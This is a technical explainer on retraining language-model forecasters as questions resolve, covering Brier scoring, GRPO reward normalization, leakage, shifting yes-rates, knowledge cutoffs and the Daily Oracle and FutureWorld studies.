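# Retraining language-model forecasters as questions resolve and the world changes

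## Forecasting questions, scores and the training loop

A language-model forecaster is a large language model that reads a question about a future event and answers with a probability. General-purpose models can do this without special preparation, but developers can also train a model for it. Once it is known whether the event happened, they compare the model's probability with the outcome and adjust the model to make better-scoring forecasts more likely. The method comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check an answer almost immediately. With forecasts, developers must wait days or months for the outcome, which also depends partly on luck. New questions resolve every day and the world keeps changing, so a forecaster trained only once may go out of date. Rolling retraining means updating the forecaster repeatedly, on a schedule or in response to a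 trigger, as more questions resolve.

### The life of a question

The writer of a forecasting question also writes the criteria for deciding it. For example, one question in the data from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. A written agreement signed by authorised representatives of both governments counts, but an informal understanding or a one-sided pause does not.

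The prediction date is December 3, 2025. The model receives summaries of news articles, the latest from December 2, and must answer from those and what it learned in pretraining. The scheduled close date is March 1, 2026. The resolution date is the day the outcome becomes known, which may differ from the close date. A signing in January would resolve the question as yes that month, but a no generally has to wait for the deadline. In this study, a separate resolver with no access to the forecast read the later news and recorded the outcome as 1 for yes or 0 for no.

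The model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its pretraining data contain little or nothing. With a cutoff in June 2025, the data can't include the outcome of the ceasefire talks, but they also lack the negotiations that November, so the prompt has to supply that information. If a developer later reuses the question with a newer model whose pretraining data run to the summer of 2026, that model may reproduce the answer from its data instead of forecasting it.

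Remembering the answer is a form of leakage, in which information from after the prediction date reaches the model through its weights, its prompt or the choice of questions. Later information can enter the prompt when a search service puts the wrong date on an article. Leakage through the choice of questions is easier to overlook. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a different event will happen by December 31, and 20 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. A developer who collects the resolved questions at the end of June will find about ten, all resolved yes. Only 20% of the full set will resolve yes, but a model that always answers yes would get every collected question right.

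Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, guarded against all of this when they built a test set from Polymarket, a market where people bet money on events. They kept only test questions whose prediction dates fell after the last resolution date in the training set. The questions also had to be originally scheduled to close by the time the data was assembled, which removes the early-yes problem. Finally, they used another language model to flag news stories containing facts not yet known on the prediction date, and dropped the affected questions.

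### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome, either 0 or 1. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and a confident mistake can score as high as 1.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. The table shows her expected score for different forecasts she might report, alongside her expected score if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

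| Reported probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score her best report is what she believes. Under plain distance it is 100%, an exaggeration. The general reason is a line of algebra: if the true chance is q, the expected Brier score of reporting p is

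(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, and the forecaster cannot change the second. A scoring rule whose expected score is best only at p = q is called strictly proper. Another example is the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is poorly calibrated if its probabilities don't match frequencies, for example if events it gives 60% happen 45% of the time. It can also fail at discrimination, which means separating events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster that answers 27% to every question in a set where 27% come true is perfectly calibrated, but its answers give no information about which events are more likely than others.

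The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score along these lines in 1973. Group together the questions that received the same probability. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, averaged over questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall yes-rate, also averaged over questions. (Murphy called this "resolution", which could be confused here with questions resolving.) Uncertainty is the overall yes-rate times one minus that rate, so it depends only on the questions.

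In an example with 100 questions, a model assigns a 10% probability to 60 of them, and 9 of those resolve yes. It assigns 60% to the other 40, and 18 of those resolve yes. The overall yes-rate is 27%.

- Calibration error: 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.15)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.0105
- Discrimination: 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.27)² + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.27)² = 0.0216
- Uncertainty: 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971

The Brier score is therefore 0.0105 − 0.0216 + 0.1971 = 0.186. Replacing every 10% with 15% and every 60% with 45% would lower it to 0.1755 through calibration alone. Lowering it further requires the model to better separate questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. Uncertainty is by far the largest term, so improvements in forecasting look small, and a set of questions with a different yes-rate can change the score even if the forecaster stays the same.

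Papers often report two related measures, expected calibration error and AUC. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the forecast and the observed frequency across bins of similar forecasts, and it is 0.09 in the example. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes received a higher probability than a randomly chosen question that resolved no, counting ties as half. It is 0.68 in the example, and the relabelling doesn't change it because the forecasts stay in the same order.

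Turtel and colleagues trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the Brier score as its reward and tested it on 965 held-out questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. Its Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165, compared with 0.204 for answering 28.5% every time. Expected calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057, and AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.751. The same model trained on the logarithmic score had a lower calibration error (0.043) and a nearly identical Brier score. This suggests that training with two rules that in theory create the same incentive can produce somewhat different forecasters. However, the main comparison rests on one training run per rule, and repeat runs showed that small differences in the overall scores depend on the random seed.

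### Learning from the outcome

For each question, the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and final probability, and its own searches if the model has search tools. The probabilities differ because sampling is random. Once the outcome is known, a program gives each rollout a reward, here the negative of its Brier score, and subtracts the group's average reward to get the rollout's advantage. The update then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. The program scores only the final probability, not the reasoning. This method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), apart from one step discussed below.

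Say that four rollouts on one question give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and that the event truly has a 30% chance.

| Forecast | Advantage if yes | Advantage if no | Average advantage at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On average the update favours the two forecasts nearest to 30%, but in the three cases in ten where the event happens, the largest boost goes to the worst of the four forecasts. A correct answer in arithmetic is rewarded every time, whereas a forecasting developer has to teach a probability using outcomes that are each either 0 or 1. Estimating a 30% frequency with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 84 independent questions of the same kind. More rollouts on one question do not help, since they all share one outcome. Going over the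 same questions again does not help either. Turtel and colleagues made a single pass in their 2025 experiments because repeated exposure to known outcomes led to severe overfitting.

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step, left out so far, matters more in forecasting than in mathematics because it can undo the Brier score's incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and two rollouts forecast 0% and 10%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen, and the 0% forecast's reward is higher by 0.01. One time in ten it happens, and the 10% forecast's reward is higher by 0.19. The 10% forecast therefore has the higher average reward, as it should. After the division, however, the forecast with the higher reward gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the margin. The 0% forecast then averages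 +0.8, so the model learns to forecast 0% for unlikely events.

In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share was 7.9%, though that model sometimes drifted into gibberish or switched languages mid-answer. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which studies GRPO on questions with random outcomes, shows theoretically that leaving out the division makes the update proportional to an unbiased estimate of the correct update. The 2026 study of scoring rules also leaves it out.

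### Fixed sets, backtests and live training

A developer can run this loop once on a fixed set of resolved questions, as the 2026 study did with 7,076 training questions drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026. A fixed set is useful for comparing rewards or models because everything else stays the same. However, it cannot show how well a model trained on questions from one period forecasts events in the next.

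In a backtest, the developer makes or scores forecasts on questions that have already resolved, while hiding all information from after each prediction date. Running the backtest in date order imitates forecasting and retraining as the period unfolded. For example, the developer trains the model on questions that had resolved by the end of March, forecasts April's questions, adds those that resolved in April to the training data, and then forecasts May's. The order must follow resolution dates as well as prediction dates, or the model will train on outcomes that nobody knew yet. The 2025 Polymarket experiments did this only partly, with one chronological training pass followed by a test on 1,265 questions from a single later period. Their best result, from averaging seven forecasts per question, was a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market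 price. A backtest can cover two years of questions in however long the computing takes, but its results become less reliable as more later information leaks into the forecasts.

Live training removes most of the risk of leakage, since the model makes its forecasts before any outcome exists. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a daily version, which stores each rollout and attaches the reward once the answer is known. The drawback is that training has to wait for questions to resolve. Live training and rolling retraining are separate choices. A developer who retrains every month on newly resolved questions, but generates the rollouts afterwards from old news, is doing rolling retraining but not live training, and still has to guard against leakage. Live rolling retraining combines the two, so the model forecasts before the outcomes exist and is updated continually as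 questions resolve.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with very good human ones on questions that resolve within months, and it is hard to say who is ahead. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times report on the contest adds that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. The institute based that claim on extrapolation from human forecasts made in 2024, which is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, by Good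 Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work. Metaculus avoids this problem in its own matches by having a team of professionals and a team of bots answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to count as a real difference, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Judging by their public descriptions, many of the leading systems make little use of the kind of training described above and are general models with research tools added. For example, the winner of the spring bot tournament, according to its maker's account as relayed by Metaculus, runs several news and web searches in parallel, passes the findings to commercial models and combines repeated forecasts. Some developers also use models they have trained themselves, but the blog Astral Codex Ten puts plain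 general models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

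## What changes over time and how to measure it

A forecaster's average Brier score can change from one quarter to the next even if the model doesn't. The questions may cover different topics, fewer of them may resolve yes, or the same evidence may no longer predict the same outcomes. All three are forms of nonstationarity. The model's knowledge also becomes outdated, because its cutoff stays fixed while the questions concern later events. A developer can sometimes correct a wrong yes-rate with simple arithmetic, but that doesn't help a model whose data predate the current government. It is therefore useful to identify which change has occurred before retraining.

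### The mix of topics and formats

Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.14 on politics and 0.22 on sport. In spring, 70% of its questions are about politics and 30% about sport, so its average is 0.164. In autumn, 40% are about politics and 60% about sport, and the average worsens to 0.188, although the score within each topic has not changed. To detect this, the developer records the share of each topic and format every month, scores each group separately, and recomputes the autumn average using the spring shares. The result is 0.164, the same as in spring, so the change in topics accounts for the whole difference.

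Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, examined about 50,000 questions from five forecasting platforms and found that the mix of topics varied considerably over time, with more sport in later periods. Training may also help least on sport. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles. On questions from the Guardian, its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3% for world news but stayed at 43.2% for sport. These groups contained only 20 and 37 questions, so the figures are rough. If the difference is real, a drift towards sport would make the same training look less valuable.

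The format of the training questions also matters. Most of the questions in that study ask for a short answer, such as a name, together with a probability. In a side experiment, training on 20,000 such questions raised the model's score on similar questions from −0.009 to 0.086, on a version of the Brier score where higher is better. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold raised it only to 0.004, though those questions spanned five years, so their age may explain part of the gap. Training on short-answer questions alone did not improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

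### The yes-rate

For a forecaster that gives the same probability p to every question in a set with yes-rate b, the earlier formula for the expected Brier score becomes

b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

If a forecaster answers 0.35 to every question because 35% of its training questions resolved yes, and the yes-rate then falls to 0.20, its expected Brier score is 0.16 + 0.0225 = 0.1825. Using the outdated yes-rate adds 0.0225 to the score, which is slightly more than the whole improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training GPT-OSS-120B.

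The raw score does not show this loss. At the old yes-rate the same forecaster scored 0.2275, so its average score has improved by 0.045 even though its calibration has worsened, because the uncertainty term has shrunk by more than the calibration error has grown. A fairer baseline is a constant forecast equal to each period's own yes-rate. The forecaster used to match that baseline and now scores 0.0225 worse.

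The developer should measure the yes-rate across all questions scheduled to close in a given month. Counting only those resolved so far overstates the rate, because a yes can resolve early. With 100 independent questions and a yes-rate near 20%, the standard error is four percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect a fall from 35% to 20%, but detecting a fall from 22% to 20% would take about 3,300 questions in each period.

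#### Correcting forecasts for a new yes-rate

A more useful forecaster gives different probabilities to different questions, and the correction for those works on odds, p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand times a factor. The factor is how much more common that evidence is among events that happen than among events that don't. If the factor is the same as before and only the yes-rate has changed, then

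new odds = old odds × [b₂/(1 − b₂)] ÷ [b₁/(1 − b₁)],

where b₁ is the old yes-rate and b₂ the new one. When the yes-rate falls from 0.35 to 0.20, the odds of every forecast shrink to 0.464 times their old value. A forecast of 0.50 has odds of 1, which become 0.464, or a probability of about 0.32.

| Forecast at a yes-rate of 0.35 | Corrected forecast at a yes-rate of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
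| 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

This assumes what statisticians call label shift, meaning that the yes-rate changes but yes questions and no questions each look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of an outbreak, which makes a disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes. Under this assumption, we can estimate the new yes-rate before any outcomes arrive. Suppose that on old questions a model's forecast was above 50% for 60% of the events that happened and for 20% of those that did not. If its forecast is above 50% for 28% of the questions in a new batch, the yes-rate b must satisfy 0.6b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.28, so b is 0.20. This works even for a badly calibrated model, provided that its forecasts for yes and no questions differ on average.

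The assumption fails if the yes-rate fell only because the mix of questions changed. Suppose half of all election questions resolve yes, but only a tenth of questions about new treaties do. If elections drop from 62.5% of the questions to 25%, the yes-rate falls from 0.35 to 0.20. A forecaster that gives 0.50 to elections and 0.10 to treaties is calibrated both before and after the change. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a yes for any given input does not. Applying the odds correction would lower the election forecasts to 0.32 and add about 0.010 to the average Brier score.

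The correction also fails if question writers lower the yes-rate by setting shorter deadlines. The opening of peace talks is good evidence for a ceasefire within a year but much weaker evidence for one within a month, so the factor in Bayes' rule changes too. Even if the factor stays the same, a model that reads current news may already have lowered its forecasts, and the correction would then count the change twice. Comparing the model's average forecast with the new yes-rate can reveal this. If the average is already near 0.20, as in the election example, no correction is needed. Overconfidence is a separate problem, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that overconfident classifiers need calibrating first.

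### When evidence stops predicting

Suppose a government with a secure majority holds 45 of 50 votes by the dates it publishes. It then loses its majority and starts announcing dates it cannot keep, and only 25 of the next 50 votes happen on time. A model trained on the earlier period still forecasts 90%, which now has an expected Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Correcting all of the model's forecasts would be a mistake, because questions about other matters are unaffected.

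If the developer suspects a particular indicator, they can count how often it appears in each period among questions that resolved yes and among those that resolved no. Both shares stay the same when only the yes-rate changes, so a change in either means that the evidence itself has changed. Usually nobody knows in advance which indicator will fail. In that case, the developer can use the model's own forecasts in place of an indicator and summarize them with AUC, which isn't affected by a change in the yes-rate alone. If AUC falls within one topic and format, the yes-rate can't be the only cause. But the fall doesn't show whether the evidence has changed its meaning, the questions have become harder, or the model has become out of date.

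### Distance from the knowledge cutoff

News articles in the prompt only partly make up for an old training cutoff, because they leave out background that the model lacks. The natural measure of a model's age is the number of months from its cutoff to each question's prediction date.

Even new models come out months after their training cutoffs. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September. Cutoffs can differ much more between models. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses questions from March 2026 onwards, and its models' cutoffs range from two weeks before that date for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 months before it for GPT-OSS-120B. A ranking of such models therefore reflects how recent their training data is as well as how skilled they are at forecasting.

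Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. *Forecast-Dojo* gives December 2025 for GPT-5.5, whereas *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives late 2024. Models' own answers are unreliable too. Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3, released in April 2025 without an official cutoff, most often answers October 2023 or June 2024. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other models on dated facts and found that what they claimed to know differed from what they could answer correctly. A better way to measure the cutoff is to test the model on events from each month and find where its accuracy falls towards chance. The fall may be gradual, since the training data may contain little about the last months before the cutoff.

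### Daily Oracle

The largest study of forecasting accuracy over time is Daily Oracle, a benchmark Dai and colleagues built from daily news. Their analysis covers 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024. For each day, they picked three articles at random and three from the biggest stories. A language model wrote up to two questions of each type per article, and each question resolved on its article's publication date. Another model checked the questions against seven criteria, including whether anyone could have known the answer before publication.

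The question writer was told to produce one true/false question with the answer yes and one with the answer no, which should keep the yes-rate near one half. A changing yes-rate therefore probably does not explain the results on that format. The score is accuracy, so the study does not show how calibration changed.

The average accuracy of eight models tested without access to articles fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end on true/false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues describe these as declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, relative to the starting accuracy. Part of the true/false decline came from refusals, which counted as wrong answers. Two Mistral models increasingly declined to predict, and their true/false accuracy fell to about 38% in 2024. The yearly average of the other six fell from 66.7% in 2020 to 57.2% in 2024.

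The study also measures the decline separately before and after each model's cutoff for the five models whose cutoff is known. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy per year.

| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | Apr 2023 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
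| GPT-3.5 | Sep 2021 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mar 2023 | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Jul 2024 | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

The model may remember events from before the cutoff, so a decline there mostly reflects thinner coverage of recent events in its training data. It is forecasting only after the cutoff. If distance from the cutoff were the main cause, the decline should steepen at that point. Dai and colleagues emphasise the cases where it did, but it steepened in only six of the ten comparisons, and the difference for GPT-3.5 on multiple choice is trivial. The periods after the cutoff are also short for the newest models, with only five months of data for Gemma.

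#### What retrieval repaired

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the five most relevant articles from their archive and varied how recent the articles could be. For Mixtral-8x7B, one of the two Mistral models, more recent articles clearly improved performance, and its refusal rate on true/false questions fell from 14–28% to 3–15%. Accuracy dropped as soon as the questions passed the date of the latest permitted article, so the benefit came from keeping the archive current.

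Retrieval did not help in every case. Llama-3-8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its cutoff than with no articles, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse with articles than without them. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that recent news improves some forecasts and harms others, for example when a model relies too heavily on a rumour.

Retrieval did not remove the downward trend either. In another test, the models received the article from which each question had been written. Accuracy rose to around 90%, but most models still did worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations are out of date, in addition to any facts they lack, and recommend continued pretraining. But a model given an article containing the answer should need almost no other knowledge of events, so the later questions may have been harder or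 less clearly written.

### Measurements on newer models

All the Daily Oracle models are now old. Chandak and colleagues tested somewhat newer ones on 302 short-answer questions that resolved between May and August 2025. Every model could read news up to one month before the resolution date, which raised accuracy by 9 to 18% across models. Accuracy and Brier scores still worsened gradually from month to month. The articles were equally fresh for each month's questions, so stale articles cannot explain the decline. However, August had only 47 questions, so at an accuracy of one third, the standard error is about seven percentage points. The trained models did better than their untrained versions throughout, but their performance also declined.

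*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) separates missing knowledge from poor prediction by giving models additional scientific background from before their cutoffs. The background helped them predict later events, but large shortfalls remained, especially on questions about timing. Some of the difficulty of predicting events after a cutoff therefore comes from forecasting itself, and a later cutoff would not remove it.

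By contrast, *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found no straightforward relation between accuracy and the recency of training data in 13 models. GPT-2 XL, with a 2017 cutoff, got 67% of 401 yes/no questions right, while LLaMA-7B, with a 2022 cutoff, got 57% of 226 right. This is weak evidence, because the models are small and old and these two were scored on different sets of questions.

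### An older model or harder questions?

Measured accuracy can fall over time because the model is ageing or because the questions are getting harder. Several details of Daily Oracle fit the second explanation. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all models, although their cutoffs are years apart. Dai and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contain more text from before that date, which is possible, but a change in the questions would also affect every model at once. They also switched to different question-writing models in autumn 2024, but this can only have affected the last few months and does not explain the earlier decline. When they tried human-written questions from forecasting platforms, accuracy fluctuated with no clear trend, which they attribute to poor question quality, sparse early coverage and a shifting mix of topics.

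Research on predicting text offers a way to separate the two explanations. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) pointed out that language models were usually tested on text from the same period as their training data, which overstates how well they generalise to the future. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019, then tested both on the same articles from those two years. The model without the later text did up to 16% worse on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next word, and the gap widened over time. Harder articles could not explain the gap, because both models were tested on the same ones.

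Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended this by training a separate small model on each year of three collections of web text. If L(s, t) is the error on year t of a model trained on year s, their measure is

L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting the error of the model trained on the test year removes that year's difficulty. The remaining error grew steadily with the distance between the training and test years, and it was larger when the training year came first. Text prediction therefore does get worse as a model ages. But Thomas and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from earlier to later test years on a test of matching scientific citations and rose on a test of news questions. Both tests end before the model's stated cutoff, so distance beyond the cutoff caused neither trend.

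For forecasting, the control model's cutoff should fall just before the prediction dates, since a model trained on the test period might remember the outcomes. Suppose a model with a cutoff in December 2025 scores 0.170 on January's questions and 0.200 on July's. A second model, with the same size and training method but a cutoff in June 2026, scores 0.190 on July's questions when given the same articles. The first model's score worsens by 0.030, of which 0.010 comes from its age and 0.020 from July's questions. Commercial models rarely allow such a controlled comparison because a newer one usually differs in more than its cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* uses several families of models trained only on text from before fixed dates, which are better suited to it.

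Neither Dai and colleagues nor Chandak and colleagues ran this comparison, but a crude version is possible with the Daily Oracle figures. Most of 2023 fell after GPT-4's cutoff but before Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude's lead on multiple-choice questions grew from 7.6 points in 2022 to 13.0 in 2023, as expected if the cutoff mattered, but its lead on true/false questions shrank from 17.7 points to 13.8. Claude may also have remembered the events of 2023, so its larger lead on multiple-choice questions could partly reflect memory rather than forecasting. There is suggestive evidence that forecasts get worse with distance from the cutoff, but the size of the effect is unknown.

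Two further checks would help identify what changed in the questions. To test the wording, a developer can have one model rewrite questions from early and late articles in random order, using the same instructions, and see whether the decline persists. To test the difficulty, the developer can score market prices from the prediction dates on the same questions. Traders keep up with events, so if the market's scores also worsen, the model's age doesn't fully explain the decline.

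All of these comparisons need many questions. With 100 questions, a score of 0.186 has a standard error of roughly 0.024, which is more than the stale yes-rate worsened the score in the example above. Scoring two models on the same questions removes much of the luck they share. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, an average difference of 0.010 reaches two standard errors at 400 questions.

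## Running a daily loop that predicts, waits and updates

FutureWorld, which Han and colleagues released in April 2026, trains a model live on a daily cycle. Each evening the model searches the web and forecasts events that should resolve the next day. A day later, the system looks up the outcomes, attaches rewards to the stored forecasts and updates the model. To handle the wait, Han and colleagues modified verl-tool, an existing training package, to run forecasting, outcome collection and updating as separate jobs.

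### Selecting 500 questions

The cycle starts with automated collection of information about upcoming events from 72 websites. Rules and templates turn this information into yes/no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be 84–85°F. Most questions also get a short description, copied from the website or written in advance by GPT-5.4. Another language model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6, reads each question with its description and removes those that nobody could resolve objectively, whose answers would be of little use, or that cover sensitive topics.

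About 2,047 questions a day pass the filter, and FutureWorld keeps 500 of them. It sorts the questions into domains by keyword and divides the 500 places among the domains as evenly as possible. If a domain has 40 places, for example, the system groups its questions into 40 clusters of similar text and draws one question from each. A simple random sample would over-represent the domains the websites cover most and would contain many near-duplicates, such as neighbouring temperature ranges for the same city.

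The draw favours typical questions. If a question lies at distance d from the centre of its cluster, its chance of selection is proportional to

exp(−d/τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the distances in that cluster. For three questions at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, τ is 0.2 and the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Dividing the places evenly also keeps the mix of topics steadier from day to day, which removes one source of nonstationarity described earlier. However, the clustering compares only the questions' wording, so it can separate questions whose outcomes depend on the same news, such as one about the oil price and one about an airline's shares.

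### Forecasting, waiting and backfilling the reward

At 20:00 the model receives each question without its description. It makes four rollouts per question, and in each it must search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores the prompt, the model's queries and reasoning, the search results and the final answer.

At 20:30 the next day, the system tries to retrieve the outcomes. Over five days, an average of 35.65% of questions had no retrievable outcome at that time, in some cases because the event had been cancelled. FutureWorld drops these questions and doesn't try again. The figures below assume that those five days were typical.

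| Stage | Questions per day | Rollouts per day |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | 2,047 | none yet |
| After resampling | 500 | 2,000 |
| Outcome found the next evening | about 322 | about 1,287 |

Eight days of training therefore use roughly 2,600 questions and 10,300 rollouts. The loop discards more than 700 rollouts a day, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that some of the outcomes would have become available a few days later. Discarding these rollouts may also bias the training set, as the next section discusses.

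In reward backfilling, the system finds the four stored rollouts for each remaining question, attaches their rewards (again the negative Brier score) and computes their advantages. All four get their rewards together, so the system never compares a group in which only some rollouts have a score. A rollout that ends without a valid probability gets a reward of −1, the same as a completely confident wrong forecast.

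The GRPO update then applies to all the text the model wrote, including its search queries, so the model can learn which queries tend to precede good forecasts. Han and colleagues mask the search results from the loss, so those tokens (words or parts of words) stay in the context but don't contribute to the update. If a rollout contains 600 tokens written by the model and 4,000 tokens of search results, only the 600 count. Without the mask, most of the update would train the model to write text resembling the web pages that happened to appear in its better-scoring rollouts.

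### Results after eight days

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, after each day. They tested each model's nine checkpoints, from day 0 to day 8, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while the Brier score and expected calibration error fell. The day-8 checkpoints did better than the untrained models in most domains. The published results are charts rather than tables, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

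The accuracy figures can mislead because a forecast of exactly 50% counts as a yes. Suppose 20% of the test questions resolve yes, and an untrained model answers 50% to all of them. Its accuracy is 20%. If training lowers every answer to 45%, accuracy rises to 80%, while the Brier score improves only from 0.25 to 0.2225. The model still gives every question the same forecast, and its Brier score is worse than the 0.16 it would get by always answering 20%.

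Questions made from templates could make it easy for a model to learn how often each type of question resolves yes. A question about whether the temperature will fall within a two-degree range usually resolves no, and a model can learn that without learning anything about weather. If the 2,600 training questions covered ten domains equally, each domain would have about 260, enough to estimate a yes-rate near 20% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Eight days is therefore long enough to learn these rates. Learning them would explain the fall in calibration error as well as better reasoning would. Comparing the models with a constant forecast for each domain, and reporting AUC, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

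#### Other question formats

Training used only yes/no questions, so Han and colleagues also tested the models on a daily benchmark with up to 50 questions in four formats. The score for each format runs from 0 to 100, and the overall score weights the four formats equally. All three models improved over five days of testing, and some trained models beat GPT-5.4 with a web-search plugin.

That comparison favors the small models, because GPT-5.4 does much better with other search software. In a separate evaluation from May 2 to May 5, GPT-5.4 averaged 34.1 with the plugin and 58.1 inside Flash-Searcher, a program that runs several searches in parallel.

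Another version of the paper tabulates the scores for a single day, before and after training.

| Model | Two options | 3–4 options | 5–26 options | Numeric | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 40 → 60 | 14.3 → 35.7 | 0 → 42.4 | 0 → 0 | 13.6 → 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 → 80 | 0 → 71.4 | 0 → 13.6 | 0 → 9.9 | 0 → 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 → 80 | 57.1 → 85.7 | 52.8 → 32.4 | 9.9 → 10.2 | 55.0 → 52.1 |

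Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three before training, did slightly worse afterwards. This drop means little by itself because the benchmark has at most five two-option questions a day and one of them is worth five points of the overall score.

The untrained Qwen2.5-3B probably scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required form, since random guessing would usually get some of the two-option questions right. If so, much of its 43.7-point gain came from learning to follow instructions or use the search tool. Those skills are useful for a forecaster, but any training that penalized invalid answers might have taught them, even if the questions weren't about the future.

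### What the shared test controls for

Testing every checkpoint on the same questions removes day-to-day differences in topic, difficulty and yes-rate, and testing them on the same day gives them the same news to search. Without these controls, daily differences could easily hide the effect of training. For example, GPT-5.4 with Flash-Searcher scored 72.6 on the daily benchmark on May 4 and 44.1 on May 5, without being retrained in between.

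The test still covers only one short period. If all 500 questions depend on the news of the same day or two, they provide less evidence than 500 independent questions. For example, if they fall into groups of ten and scores within each group have a correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as 180 independent questions. The charts show 95% intervals from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test data. If the bootstrap resampled questions one at a time, the intervals are too narrow.

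The design also can't show whether the daily schedule contributed anything. The day-8 checkpoint has had both more training and more recent training than the day-1 checkpoint. Two further runs would help separate these effects.

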